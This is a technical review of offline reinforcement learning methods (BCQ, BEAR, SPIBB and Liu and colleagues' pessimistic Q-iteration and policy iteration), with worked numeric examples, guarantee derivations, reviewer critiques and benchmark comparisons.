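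They built two small problems to show this, with episodes of two and ten steps. They ran every method 100 times at each sample size and counted how often it converged to the optimal policy. The ten-step problem is a combination lock, a chain in which only one sequence of actions leads to the last state. Each action in that sequence has a high probability in the data given its state, but the probabilities multiply. If each is 1/2, one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reaches the last state on average.

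A version with round numbers shows the damage. At each step, the data policy either stops or continues, with equal chance. Stopping at the first step pays 0.3, and stopping later pays nothing. Continuing ten times pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. There is no discounting, so the best policy is to stop at once, which half of all logged episodes do. Unconstrained fitted Q-iteration with a table goes wrong whenever the few episodes that reached the end happen to average more than 0.3:

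| Episodes in the log | Expected number that reach the end | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 98 | 1% |

BCQ and BEAR give these same results if they know the action probabilities exactly, because every action has probability 1/2. A threshold below 1/2 permits every action, and one above 1/2 forbids every action, including the correct first move. In the problem that Liu and colleagues built, both methods did badly because they backed up values from states that the log rarely reached. Here f(ε) is very small, so the failure agrees with Kumar and colleagues' theory.

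SPIBB with a known data policy works on the lock. In a log of 1,000 episodes, each action has fewer than ten trials at each of the last four steps, so the backups there average over the data policy, which picks each action equally often. Each of these four backups halves the value of a lucky final reward of 1. The value backed up to the earlier steps is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, well below the 0.3 for stopping.

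### The rare transition

Laroche and colleagues assume that the learner knows the data policy. This is reasonable when a company wants to improve a dialogue system it designed. But nobody has a formula for how physicians choose treatments, so a learner must estimate the probabilities from the medical records themselves. Liu and colleagues' two-step problem with a rare transition shows what can go wrong.

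In a simple case of the same kind, the first action is a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble. The gamble usually pays nothing, but one time in 50 it leads to a rare state with ten actions. The data policy chooses uniformly among them, and each pays 100 with probability 0.1. The rare state is worth 10, so the gamble is worth 0.2, and the sure reward is better.

Now suppose the log contains 50 gambles, one of which reached the rare state and won the prize. If SPIBB is given the data policy, it assigns the winning action its true probability of 0.1. With the untried actions still at their initial value of 0, the rare state is valued at 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the gamble at 0.2. If the data policy is instead estimated, the only action recorded in the rare state gets probability 1. The state's value becomes 100, the gamble's becomes 2, and the learner takes the gamble. BCQ makes the same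 mistake at any threshold below 1, because the winning action's estimated probability is 1.

A bigger log can make this worse for a while. A learner that has never seen the rare state makes the right choice, but the state appears in 64% of logs with 50 gambles, compared with 18% of logs with ten. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the earlier methods' success rates fell as the sample grew and rare events began to appear, and recovered only when the sample was very large.

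*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for SPIBB in finite problems when the learner estimates the data policy from the log. These bounds are compatible with the 100-run experiment because they limit how far the learned policy can fall below the data policy, while the experiment counts a run as a success only if it reaches the optimal policy. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, SPIBB with estimated probabilities was the best of the earlier methods and tied with their method at most settings.

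### The deep versions and what followed

The deep versions of BCQ and BEAR were a large improvement on unconstrained learning, but the published comparisons between them conflict. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on data from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin, and BCQ did little more than imitate the data. The D4RL benchmark, a public collection of offline datasets, gave the opposite ranking on similar data. Liu and colleagues quote its scores, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

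| Simulated robot | Unconstrained (soft actor-critic) | Imitation | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −4.3 | 36.1 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| Hopper | 0.8 | 29.0 | 54.5 | 47.6 |
| Walker | 0.9 | 6.6 | 53.1 | 33.2 |

A later version of the BEAR code scored higher, so the ranking probably depends partly on implementation. Implementation differences are much less likely to explain the gap between the first column and the last two.

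BCQ soon became a standard baseline. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that a version for discrete actions beat every earlier algorithm tested on several Atari games with logs from a single policy. Liu and colleagues found the optimal policy in both of their small problems by filtering state-action pairs according to their frequency. For continuous control, they kept BCQ's architecture and added a filter on states.

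Later methods, including conservative Q-learning, also restrict or penalise actions according to their probability in the data. A gap remains between the proofs and the deep algorithms. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls connecting offline theory to practical algorithm design an ongoing challenge.

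## Limiting backups by state-action density: pessimistic Q-iteration

BCQ and BEAR check how common an action is within a state, so they allow actions in states that rarely appear in the log. Liu and colleagues instead check how often the state and action appear together, so a pair can be too rare because either the action or the state is unusual. They leave the rest of fitted Q-iteration unchanged.

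### The filter and the two algorithms

The learner first needs μ̂, an estimate of the data distribution μ. In a small finite problem, μ̂(s, a) is the share of log entries that contain the pair (s, a). With continuous states it has to come from a density model fitted to the log. The user then picks a threshold b, and the support filter is

ζ(s, a) = 1 if μ̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise.

The filtered backup multiplies each next-step value by the filter before taking the maximum:

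(T_ζ f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) · f(s′, a′) ]

Liu and colleagues assume that all values lie between 0 and a maximum V, so a rejected pair gets the lowest possible value, 0. SPIBB would still back up that pair's estimated value, weighted by how often the data policy takes the action.

Pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI) takes a dataset, a function class F, the estimate μ̂ and the threshold b.

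1. Start with any function f₀ in F.
2. For each transition i, compute a target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of ζ(s′ᵢ, a′) · fₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ, a′).
3. Choose the fₖ in F with the smallest mean squared difference between fₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) and yᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then output the policy that takes the action with the highest ζ(s, a) · f_K(s, a) in each state.

The algorithm applies the filter in steps 2 and 4. Without it in step 4, the backups would still be sound, but the final policy could pick a rare action whose estimated value is high by chance. Step 3 does not use the filter, so transitions that start from rare pairs stay in the regression, but the algorithm never uses the values it fits for those pairs. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary fitted Q-iteration. If the filter rejects every action in a state, the actions all tie at 0 and the choice is arbitrary.

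The companion algorithm, pessimistic policy iteration (PPI), evaluates one policy at a time instead of taking a maximum in every target. It also needs a policy class Π, the set of policies it may return.

1. Start with a policy π₀.
2. Evaluate the current policy π with K rounds of regression, using the targets yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′ᵢ) · ζ(s′ᵢ, a′) · f(s′ᵢ, a′), where f is the function from the previous round.
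3. Choose as the next policy the π in Π with the highest average, over the states in the log, of Σ over a of π(a|s) · ζ(s, a) · f(s, a).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then output the last policy.

Any probability that a policy puts on a rejected action contributes zero value in steps 2 and 3. PPI takes more computation than PQI, running 2,500 regressions instead of 50 when T = K = 50. But its guarantee is cleaner, and Π can be restricted, for example to rules simple enough for a hospital to write down.

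### One step on the 101-arm example

The log has 1,000 entries, so with b = 0.01 an action needs at least ten entries to pass the filter. One round of regression gives the same estimates as before: 0.7 for the good action, 1 for about 50 of the rare actions and 0 for the others. The good action has an estimated density of 0.9, so it keeps its estimate. Each rare action has a density of 0.001, so the filter sets its value to 0. The policy takes the good action and loses nothing, whereas fitted Q-iteration lost 0.2. Any threshold above 0.001 and up to 0.9 gives the same result. If this choice comes at the end of a longer process, the value passed back to the preceding state is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is correct, instead of the 0.9 that fitted Q-iteration would pass back.

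The example has one state, so the density of a state-action pair equals the probability of the action, and BCQ with a threshold of 0.01 does equally well. The two rules differ only when the log reaches some states more often than others. With b set to ten entries, as Liu and colleagues did on their small problems, the density filter also leads to the right choice in the previous section's combination lock and rare-state gamble. In a lock log of 1,000 episodes, each action at the seventh step has about eight entries, so the filter sets the value of everything beyond the sixth step to 0 and the learner stops at once. The winning action in the gamble has one entry, so the learner takes the sure reward.

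Pessimism happens to be correct in both cases. If the prize in the gamble were 1,000 instead of 100, the gamble would be worth 2, compared with a sure reward of 1. But the filter would hide this higher value until some action in the rare state had ten entries, which takes thousands of gambles.

The fallback value of 0 matters too. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the 101-arm example, the good action's average becomes −0.3 while the rejected actions still get 0, so the filtered maximum picks a rejected action. A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked whether negative rewards would be a limitation, and they are for the algorithm as written. One repair is to give rejected pairs the lowest possible return instead of 0. Another is to add a constant to every reward, but that is safe only when all episodes have the same length, because otherwise it adds more to the return of longer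 episodes.

### Which policies count as supported

A filter that hides part of the problem cannot promise the optimal policy, so the guarantee needs a smaller target. The supported policy class contains every policy whose occupancy puts at most ε_ζ on pairs that the filter rejects:

Σ over (s, a) with ζ(s, a) = 0 of dπ(s, a) ≤ ε_ζ

The sum is the policy's probability of leaving the support. Occupancy is discounted, so leaving late counts for less than leaving early. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays on supported pairs for 20 steps and then leaves for good has a leaving probability of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. It would have to stay for 44 steps to bring this below 1%.

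In the 101-arm example with b = 0.01, a policy that always takes the good action has probability 0 of taking an action with density below b. For the data policy, which takes rare actions, this probability is 0.1, so it falls outside the class if ε_ζ is 0.05. The policy that collected the data therefore may not count as supported.

The coverage coefficient enters through a second quantity, U. This is the highest density that any policy can put on a single state-action pair at a single time step, even if the policy changes its rules over time. On a pair that passes the filter, a policy's density is at most U and the estimated data density is at least b. Their ratio is at most

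C = U/b.

The classical analysis has to assume that a coefficient C exists for every candidate policy, and the size of C depends on the data. Here the user sets C by choosing b, and this choice also determines which policies the guarantee covers. In the invented medical log from the first section, 9,000 patients received the standard treatment, 990 received an alternative and 10 received a dangerous drug. This is a one-step problem in which a policy can put all its probability on one treatment, so U = 1.

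| Threshold b | Records needed | C = U/b | Treatments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | Standard |
| 0.05 | 500 | 20 | Standard, alternative |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 2,000 | All three |

All-policy coverage would need a coefficient of 1,000 on this log, regardless of the user's goal. A user who only wants to compete with the standard treatment and the alternative can work with a coefficient of 20.

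The environment determines U, which restricts the choice. In a finite problem U is at most 1, and it equals 1 whenever the process always starts in the same state, because a policy can then put all its probability on one pair at the first step. Densities add up to 1, so at most 1/b pairs can pass the filter. With U = 1, a coefficient of C = 100 gives b = 0.01, so the supported region contains at most 100 state-action pairs. A larger region with the same C requires a smaller U, meaning that no policy can concentrate its probability on any one pair.

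For continuous states, Liu and colleagues show that U is finite if the starting distribution, the transitions and the policies all have bounded densities. Transitions with Gaussian noise meet this condition, but deterministic transitions do not, because the next state is then a single point with infinite density. The simulated robots on which they tested the method are deterministic, so the condition fails there, although U could still be finite for some other reason.

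### The guarantee for policy iteration

Let π̃ be any policy in the supported class, and let L = ln(|F||Π|/δ), where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies in the two classes. Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the policy PPI returns after at least K rounds of improvement falls short of π̃ by at most the sum of these terms:

| Term | Where it comes from |
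|---|---|
| 4C/(1 − γ)³ · √(419 V² L / 3n) | Sample error: the log has only n transitions |
| 8C√ε_F / (1 − γ)³ | Completeness error: F cannot represent the filtered backups |
| 6CVε_μ / (1 − γ)³ | Density-estimation error: μ̂ differs from μ |
| 2Cε_Π / (1 − γ)² | Policy error: Π cannot represent the best filtered choice |
| 3γᴷ⁻¹V / (1 − γ)² | Each policy evaluation stops after K rounds |
| Vε_ζ / (1 − γ) | π̃ sometimes leaves the support |

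All but the last two terms depend on C. If γ = 0.9 and the comparator has 1% of its occupancy on rejected pairs, leaving the support weakens the guarantee by at most a tenth of V. The sample error shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as in modern analyses of unconstrained fitted Q-iteration.

The completeness error ε_F is the largest mean squared distance, over all functions in F and all policies in Π, from a filtered backup to the nearest function in F. A class can be complete for ordinary Bellman backups but not for filtered ones, or the reverse. In the earlier two-state process, the true value function is (0.9, 1), and the class containing only that function is complete for ordinary backups. If the filter rejects s₂ because only 1% of the data come from there, the filtered backup of (0.9, 1) is (0, 1), which is not in the class. The mean squared error is then 0.99 × 0.9² = 0.80, and collecting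 more data does not reduce it.

The density-estimation error ε_μ is the total variation distance between μ̂ and μ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs. The bound is very sensitive to this error. With γ = 0.9 and C = 100, the multiplier is 600,000 times V, so ε_μ would have to be below about two in ten million to keep this term under a tenth of V. For a finite problem, Liu and colleagues bound ε_μ by roughly the square root of |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2n), plus a term that is smaller than the first when n is large. Estimating a density well is often no easier than the learning problem it is meant to help solve, and one of the reviewers doubted that it could work in large environments with datasets of reasonable size.

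All the constants are crude. Take γ = 0.9, C = 100, L = 20, V = 1 and a million transitions, and suppose that every other error is zero. The sample-error term alone is

4 × 100 / 0.001 × √(419 × 20 / 3,000,000) ≈ 21,000,

on a problem where no policy can lose more than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ transitions. The theorem describes how the loss scales with the data, the horizon and the threshold, and nobody could use it to certify a particular policy.

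Two corollaries cover the cases users are likely to care about. The first assumes that some optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its occupancy on state-action pairs whose true density is 2b or less. That policy then belongs to the supported class with ε_ζ = ε + Cε_μ, so the theorem compares the learned policy with the optimum. The margin between b and 2b leaves room for errors in μ̂. This condition is single-policy coverage, up to the factor U. A reviewer objected that it is unclear when the condition holds for a reasonable ε. One cannot check this from the logged data alone, because it depends on which pairs an unknown optimal policy visits.

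The second corollary compares the learned policy with the data policy in a finite problem. It requires b to be no larger than the smallest nonzero density in the data, so that the data policy never leaves the support. In the 101-arm example, this means b must be at most 0.001, which lets the rare actions pass the filter. PPI would then pick a rare action whose sampled reward happened to be high and earn 0.5, while the data policy earns 0.68. The corollary still holds, because with δ = 0.05 its bound on the shortfall is about 101,000, even for a single step.

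### The guarantee for Q-iteration

PQI has a similar guarantee with a shorter horizon factor and one extra term. With L = ln(|F|/δ), and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learned policy falls short of any supported policy π̃ by at most

2C/(1 − γ)² · { √(208 V² L / 3n) + 2√ε′_F + Vε_μ + ‖Q̃ − T_ζQ̃‖ } + (2γᴷ + ε_ζ) · V/(1 − γ).

Here ε′_F is the completeness error for the filtered maximum. With the same numbers as before, the sample-error term is about 745 instead of 21,000, mostly because it lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

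The extra term is the residual ‖Q̃ − T_ζQ̃‖. Q̃ is the comparator's Q-function in a version of the process where taking an unsupported action ends the episode with no reward, and the residual is the root-mean-square difference, over the data, between Q̃ and its filtered backup. The two can differ because PQI always backs up the supported action with the highest value, while the comparator may choose another. Suppose state s gives no reward and always leads to x, where two well-recorded actions give rewards of 1 and 0.6 and end the episode. If the comparator takes the action with reward 0.6, its value at s is 0.54 when γ = 0.9, but the filtered backup gives 0.9, a difference of 0.36. The difference would be zero for a comparator that takes the better action.

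So the guarantee is looser against a mediocre comparator than against a good one, which is odd, since a policy that nearly matches the good one also beats the mediocre one. Liu and colleagues say that the residual is not always small but can often be negligible in practice. It also looks avoidable. The policy that takes the best supported action in every state, and stops with no further reward where there is none, has a residual of exactly zero. No supported policy can beat it by more than the loss from leaving the support, which the bound already includes. Applying the argument to that policy first should give the same guarantee without the residual.

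### Comparison with the unconstrained bound

With C = 100 for every policy and the other numbers unchanged, Jamieson's bound for fitted Q-iteration has a sample-error term of about 40. The bound is smaller than either pessimistic bound. It grows with the square root of C rather than with C itself, and it needs no density estimate. One reviewer asked why the policy-iteration bound in the submitted paper had an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) compared with Chen and Jiang's. In the final version, Liu and colleagues answer that their dependence on the horizon matches the standard analysis of policy iteration.

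Jamieson's bound requires C = 100 to hold for every policy the algorithm could return, and the dangerous drug alone rules that out on the medical log. The pessimistic bound remains finite for any positive b, even if some candidate policies go entirely outside the data. Poor coverage instead lowers the quality of the best policy in the supported class.

Another drawback of the filter is that it compares the data density with a fixed number and ignores which state-action pairs a particular policy visits, so U/b can greatly overstate the real density ratio. In the 101-arm example with b = 0.01, C is 100, while the good action's own coefficient is 1.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that filtering on the density ratio itself would remove the need for U and always keep the data policy in the supported class. That filter would differ for every policy the algorithm encounters, and they leave it to future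 work.

### Choosing the threshold

For finite problems, Liu and colleagues recommend b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of entries the user considers enough for a reliable estimate. This is sensible but conflicts with the theorem, because if b shrinks in proportion to 1/n, C grows in proportion to n, and the sample-error term, C/√n, grows with the log. The bound improves with more data only if b shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. A fixed b meets this condition, but then a pair with a density just below b stays hidden however large the log gets.

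Another rule of thumb in their appendix is to use the largest threshold that still keeps a significant fraction of the state-action space. For continuous states, they set the threshold at a percentile of the estimated density so that the filter removes outliers.

They also propose a diagnostic that needs no new interaction. After training, the user averages ζ(s, π(s)) over the logged states, which gives the share of those states where the learned policy's action passes the filter. If the share is too small, the filter is cutting off too many backups, and the user should lower b and rerun the algorithm.

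This check can detect a threshold that is too high, but not one that is too low. At b = 0 every pair passes and the average is exactly 1. In the 101-arm example, b = 0.001 also gives an average of 1, even though the learner has picked a rare action that looks good only by chance. The average is also taken over the logged states, while the learned policy may mostly visit others.

### CartPole

The first benchmark was CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the only actions are pushing a cart left or right. Liu and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 bins and collected 10,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that sometimes acted at random. They varied the share of random actions from 10% to 90%, so the data ranged from narrow to very exploratory, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The baselines were unconstrained Q-iteration, BCQ with a threshold, SPIBB and plain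 imitation of the data.

PQI did well across the whole range. The final paper describes it as always better than or close to both imitation and unconstrained Q-iteration, which none of the other methods managed. The submitted version had said "always better", but a reviewer pointed out that imitation seemed to win at some of the lower noise levels. With two actions there are 20,000 state-action pairs, so the log holds half an entry per pair on average. The density bound above is then well over 1 for ε_μ, a distance that can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous and the theorem doesn't explain why PQI worked here.

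For each method and noise level, the paper shows the best threshold from a set:

| Method | Threshold applies to | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| PQI | Density of the pair | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 |
| SPIBB | Density of the pair | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| BCQ | Probability of the action | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |

For PQI these values correspond to 5, 10 and 50 log entries. The best threshold was higher when the data policy was less random. According to the appendix, exploratory data are spread thinly over many pairs, so a threshold that works on narrow data would remove much more of the state-action space.

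"Best" here means the highest score in the simulator. A learner with only a fixed log has no such score because it can't try out each policy, so the curves show what each method could achieve with a well-informed user. Picking the best of several noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. If the settings were equally good and their measured averages had independent errors, the overestimate would be about 1.2 standard errors for the best of five and 0.8 for the best of three. This slightly favours SPIBB and BCQ, which had more tries. In the submitted version the effect worked against BCQ, which had only two thresholds against three for PQI, and a reviewer warned that the inconsistency could invalidate the conclusions. The larger sets for the baselines address that complaint but not the choice by simulator score. A user with medical records would have to set b by judgement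 and the diagnostic.

### Simulated robots

For continuous control, Liu and colleagues put the filter on top of BCQ's architecture and called the result PQL, for pessimistic Q-learning. BCQ already limits the actions, so PQL adds a filter on states only. A second generative model, a variational autoencoder fitted to the logged states, gives each state a score for how typical it is, and the filter rejects next states that score below the second percentile of the log. The target becomes

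y = r + γ · ζ(s′) · max over sampled a′ of f(s′, a′),

with 100 actions a′ sampled from BCQ's model of the data and f computed as in BCQ. The code replaces the hard cut-off with a steep sigmoid.

The submitted version tested this only on the one-legged hopper, with 100,000 transitions from a noisy near-optimal policy. BCQ learned a good policy but then got worse as training continued, while the version with the state filter stayed stable. A reviewer noticed that BCQ scored around 1,000 here but around 2,500 in a seemingly comparable experiment in the BCQ paper, and was not satisfied with the explanation in the reply.

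The final version instead uses the three D4RL tasks from the previous section's table, with the same baseline scores. PQL scored higher than BCQ on the hopper (75.2 against 54.5) and the walker (68.1 against 53.1), but lower on the half-cheetah (38.4 against 40.7). The PQL scores are averages over five seeds after 500,000 training steps. Imitation alone scored 36.1 on the half-cheetah, so none of the methods that limit backups did much better than imitation on that task.

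A gain of 15 to 20 points on two tasks out of three is promising, but the table gives no error bars, and results in this field vary a lot between seeds. The tasks run in the MuJoCo simulator, and one reviewer wrote that conclusions of this kind would need "well more than two of the smallest mujoco environments". Liu and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, which is a fair description.

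Another reviewer made a more basic objection, that the density filter reduces to a filter on actions for these robots. Their dynamics are deterministic and the logs are whole trajectories, so the state after a logged transition is about as frequent in the log as the state before it. These conditions do not make the two filters equivalent in general. The combination lock of the previous section is also deterministic and its log consists of trajectories, yet the filters behave very differently there, because the density halves at every step while the action probability stays at one half. The objection is stronger when states are continuous. Almost every state then occurs exactly once, so counts cannot rank them, and any difference in density depends on which states the autoencoder treats as similar. The theorem assumes that the error of this density model is known, but nobody measured it for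 the robots.

### Where the scores stand now

The three robot tasks are still standard, and scores have risen considerably since 2020. The logs come from a half-trained policy that reaches about a third of the expert's performance, according to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026). *DPDP* (2026) compares several variants of a method that plans whole trajectories with a generative model, and *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a wider set of recent methods. The highest score in each comparison is below, next to the 2020 results.

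| Task | BCQ | PQL | *DPDP* | *Shortcut Trajectory Planning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 54.5 | 75.2 | 84.3 | 97.2 |
| Walker | 53.1 | 68.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 40.7 | 38.4 | 51.9 | 69.1 |

The comparison across years is rough because the *DPDP* scores are for a later release of the datasets. Even so, PQL is no longer competitive on any of the three.

Newer methods mostly get their gains in other ways. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach of training a policy to take high-value actions, with a penalty for straying from the data. In recent work the policy is a diffusion or flow model, a generative network that can represent several distinct good actions in the same state. The penalty largely replaces BCQ's generative model and, like BCQ, constrains actions given the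 state.

Some recent work drops pessimism about values. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, argue that penalising uncertain regions makes learners too cautious to generalise. Their method instead samples from several learned models of the environment and gives more weight to those that are consistent with the current value estimates. They report better results than state-of-the-art baselines on standard benchmarks. The method still limits how far the learner can stray from the data by using a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the policy near a reference policy.

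## Why the density filter gives a guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove their bounds by comparing policies in an altered copy of the decision process, where a policy that leaves the supported region stops and earns no further reward. The algorithms never use this copy, but it helps the proof because filtered values, which can look arbitrary in the original process, are the true values of particular policies in the altered one.

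### A process with a stopping action

The altered process adds one action, "stop", to every state. Stopping gives a reward of 0 and leads to a final state where every later reward is 0. Nothing else changes, so a log from the original process is also a valid log from the altered one, and a policy that never stops has the same value in both.

In an example process with three states, every episode starts in state 1, γ = 0.9, and the filter's threshold is b = 0.05. Most logged episodes end before reaching state 3, so the log contains little data about it.

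| State | Action | Result | Share of the log | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Pays 0.3 and ends | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | Right | Pays 0 and leads to state 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | Left | Pays 0.4 and ends | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Pays 0.5 and leads to state 3 | 19.99% | 1 |
| 3 | Right (the only action) | Pays 1 and ends | 0.01% | 0 |

The projection of a policy π, written Ξπ, replaces every rejected action with stopping:

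(Ξπ)(a|s) = ζ(s, a) · π(a|s) for each ordinary action a

(Ξπ)(stop|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · (1 − ζ(s, a))

If a policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the filter rejects the last one, the projected policy still chooses the first two with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1.

Rewards are never negative, so stopping early cannot increase a policy's value. The performance-difference lemma gives the size of the loss. Let J(π) be the policy's value in the original process, J′ the value in the altered one, and Q′ the Q-function of the projected policy. Then

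J(π) − J′(Ξπ) = Σₜ γᵗ · E[ (1 − ζ(sₜ, aₜ)) · Q′(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation follows the path of π. Each rejected action costs at most V, the largest possible value. The discounted sum of the probabilities of taking one is the policy's leaving probability divided by (1 − γ). A supported policy, whose leaving probability is at most ε_ζ, therefore loses at most Vε_ζ/(1 − γ).

In the example, the policy that always goes right earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26. Its projection stops in state 3 and earns 0.45, a loss of 0.81. The leaving probability is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and V is 1.4, so the bound on the loss is 1.4 × 0.081 / 0.1 = 1.13.

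The bound is much looser for policies that leave and stay out, because it adds a loss for every rejected action even though the projected policy can stop only once. The earlier policy that leaves for good after 20 steps has a leaving probability of 0.12, so the bound is 1.2V. The actual loss is at most 0.12V, because the discounted return after step 20 is at most 0.9²⁰V.

### What the filtered backup computes

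When pessimistic policy iteration (PPI) evaluates a policy π, the value of the next state s′ in its targets is

Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) · ζ(s′, a′) · f(s′, a′).

In the altered process, the projected policy Ξπ takes each ordinary action a′ with probability π(a′|s′) · ζ(s′, a′), and otherwise it stops and gets 0. Its next-state value is Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) · ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′), the same sum that the filtered backup uses for π. The filtered evaluation backup for π is therefore the ordinary evaluation backup for Ξπ, and repeating it converges to the true Q-function of Ξπ.

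For the policy that always goes right, the backup converges to 0.5 for going right in state 2 and 0.45 for going right in state 1. These are the values of going right twice and then stopping. The policy earns 1.26, so the estimate is too low but safe.

This safety depends on the sign of the rewards. If the reward in state 3 were −1, always going right would give a return of −0.36, but the filtered estimate would still be 0.45.

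### Moving the error onto the data

The analysis of unconstrained fitted Q-iteration requires a coverage coefficient for the learned policy, which is not known in advance. Projection removes that requirement. In every state, a projected policy either takes an action that passes the filter or stops, and stopping has a value of exactly 0. Errors in the fitted function therefore matter only where the filter is 1.

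On those pairs, the density d(s, a) of any policy is at most C · μ̂(s, a), where C = U/b as before. Let g be the error of one regression, with root-mean-square size ε on the data, and let ε_μ again be the density-estimation error. Then

The expectation of ζ|g| under d is at most C times the expectation of |g| under μ̂. The expectation of |g| under μ̂ exceeds its expectation under μ by at most Vε_μ, and its expectation under μ is at most ε. Therefore E_d[ζ|g|] ≤ C · (ε + Vε_μ).

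The first inequality uses the density ratio. The second replaces the estimated density with the true one, which changes the average by at most V times the distance between the two densities. The third holds because a mean absolute error is never larger than the root-mean-square error.

In the three-state example, U = 1 because every episode starts in state 1, so C is 1/0.05 = 20. The policy that always goes right has a coverage coefficient of 0.081/0.0001 = 810, which comes entirely from state 3. The projected policy never acts in state 3, so the proof does not use that ratio.

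In pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI), each round adds a new regression error to γ times the previous round's error, which gives a total of C(ε + Vε_μ)/(1 − γ). The greedy choice can lose up to twice that total at every step, because the Q-estimate may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the comparator's. Summing over the discounted steps gives the factor 2C/(1 − γ)² in the theorem.

PPI's factor is 1/(1 − γ)³ because errors accumulate in three ways, one more than in PQI. Evaluation errors build up over the K regressions. Switching policy based on wrong values can then lower the value at every later step. Finally, each improvement round adds a new loss, while the old gap to the comparator shrinks only by the factor γ. With γ = 0.9, these three effects multiply to 1,000, compared with 100 for PQI.

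The last step returns to the original process. Projecting the comparator lowers its value by at most Vε_ζ/(1 − γ), and the learned policy's value in the original process is at least its projection's value in the altered one. If the learned policy reaches a state where the filter rejects every action, the proof counts its reward from there on as zero.

### When the data cover an optimal policy

If an optimal policy has at most a fraction ε of its occupancy on pairs whose true density is 2b or less, its leaving probability is at most ε + Cε_μ. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the Cε_μ term comes from pairs whose true density is above 2b but whose estimated density is below b.

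For each such pair, the estimate is too low by more than b. The underestimates sum to ε_μ, so there are at most ε_μ/b of these pairs. The optimal policy puts at most U on each, so it puts at most Uε_μ/b = Cε_μ on all of them together. For example, with b = 0.001, ε_μ = 0.005 and U = 0.02, at most five pairs are affected, and the optimal policy puts at most 10% of its occupancy on them.

This adds VCε_μ/(1 − γ) to the PPI bound, which already contains 6CVε_μ/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9, the existing term is 600 times as large as the new one.

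The assumption is stronger than assuming that the optimal policy has a small coverage coefficient, because the filter rejects rare pairs even if the optimal policy hardly visits them. If there are N state-action pairs and the optimal policy's coefficient is C⋆, its occupancy on pairs with density 2b or less can be as high as 2bNC⋆. Keeping this below ε requires b = ε/(2NC⋆), which makes C = 2UNC⋆/ε. With N = 1,000, C⋆ = 2, U = 1 and ε = 0.01, C is 400,000, even though the log covers the optimal policy well.

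### Competing with the data policy

The safe-improvement corollary uses the data policy as the comparator in a finite problem. Liu and colleagues choose classes large enough that approximation error hardly matters. The policy class contains all deterministic policies, at most |A|^|S| of them, and the function class contains every table whose entries lie on a grid with spacing 1/n. The logarithms of the class sizes grow only in proportion to the number of states or state-action pairs, times a logarithmic factor. Apart from such factors and the error from stopping after K rounds, the learned policy falls short of the data policy by at most a constant times

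V/(b(1 − γ)³) · ( √(|S||A|/n) + |S||A|/n ).

The proof has a small gap where it concludes that the data policy never leaves the support because b is at most the smallest non-zero true density. The filter compares b with the estimated density, not the true one. A pair whose true density is exactly b has a roughly even chance of an estimate below b, in which case the filter rejects an action that the data policy takes. Setting b below half the smallest non-zero true density fixes this, because the argument for the optimal policy then also bounds the data policy's probability of leaving the support by Cε_μ.

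Liu and colleagues compare their guarantee with SPIBB's, in which the minimum number of trials, N, corresponds to their bn. SPIBB's bound shrinks as 1/√(bn), while theirs shrinks as 1/(b√n), which is ten times larger at b = 0.01. Their bound also has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³ where SPIBB's has 1/(1 − γ), and they attribute this difference to their algorithm not being designed for tabular problems.

### The residual term in the Q-iteration bound

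The altered process also shows how to avoid the residual ‖Q̃ − T_ζQ̃‖ in the PQI theorem. Liu and colleagues explain the term by saying that the fixed point of the filtered maximum "may not be any policy's value function". This is true in the original process, but the proof takes place in the altered one, where the fixed point is a policy's value function.

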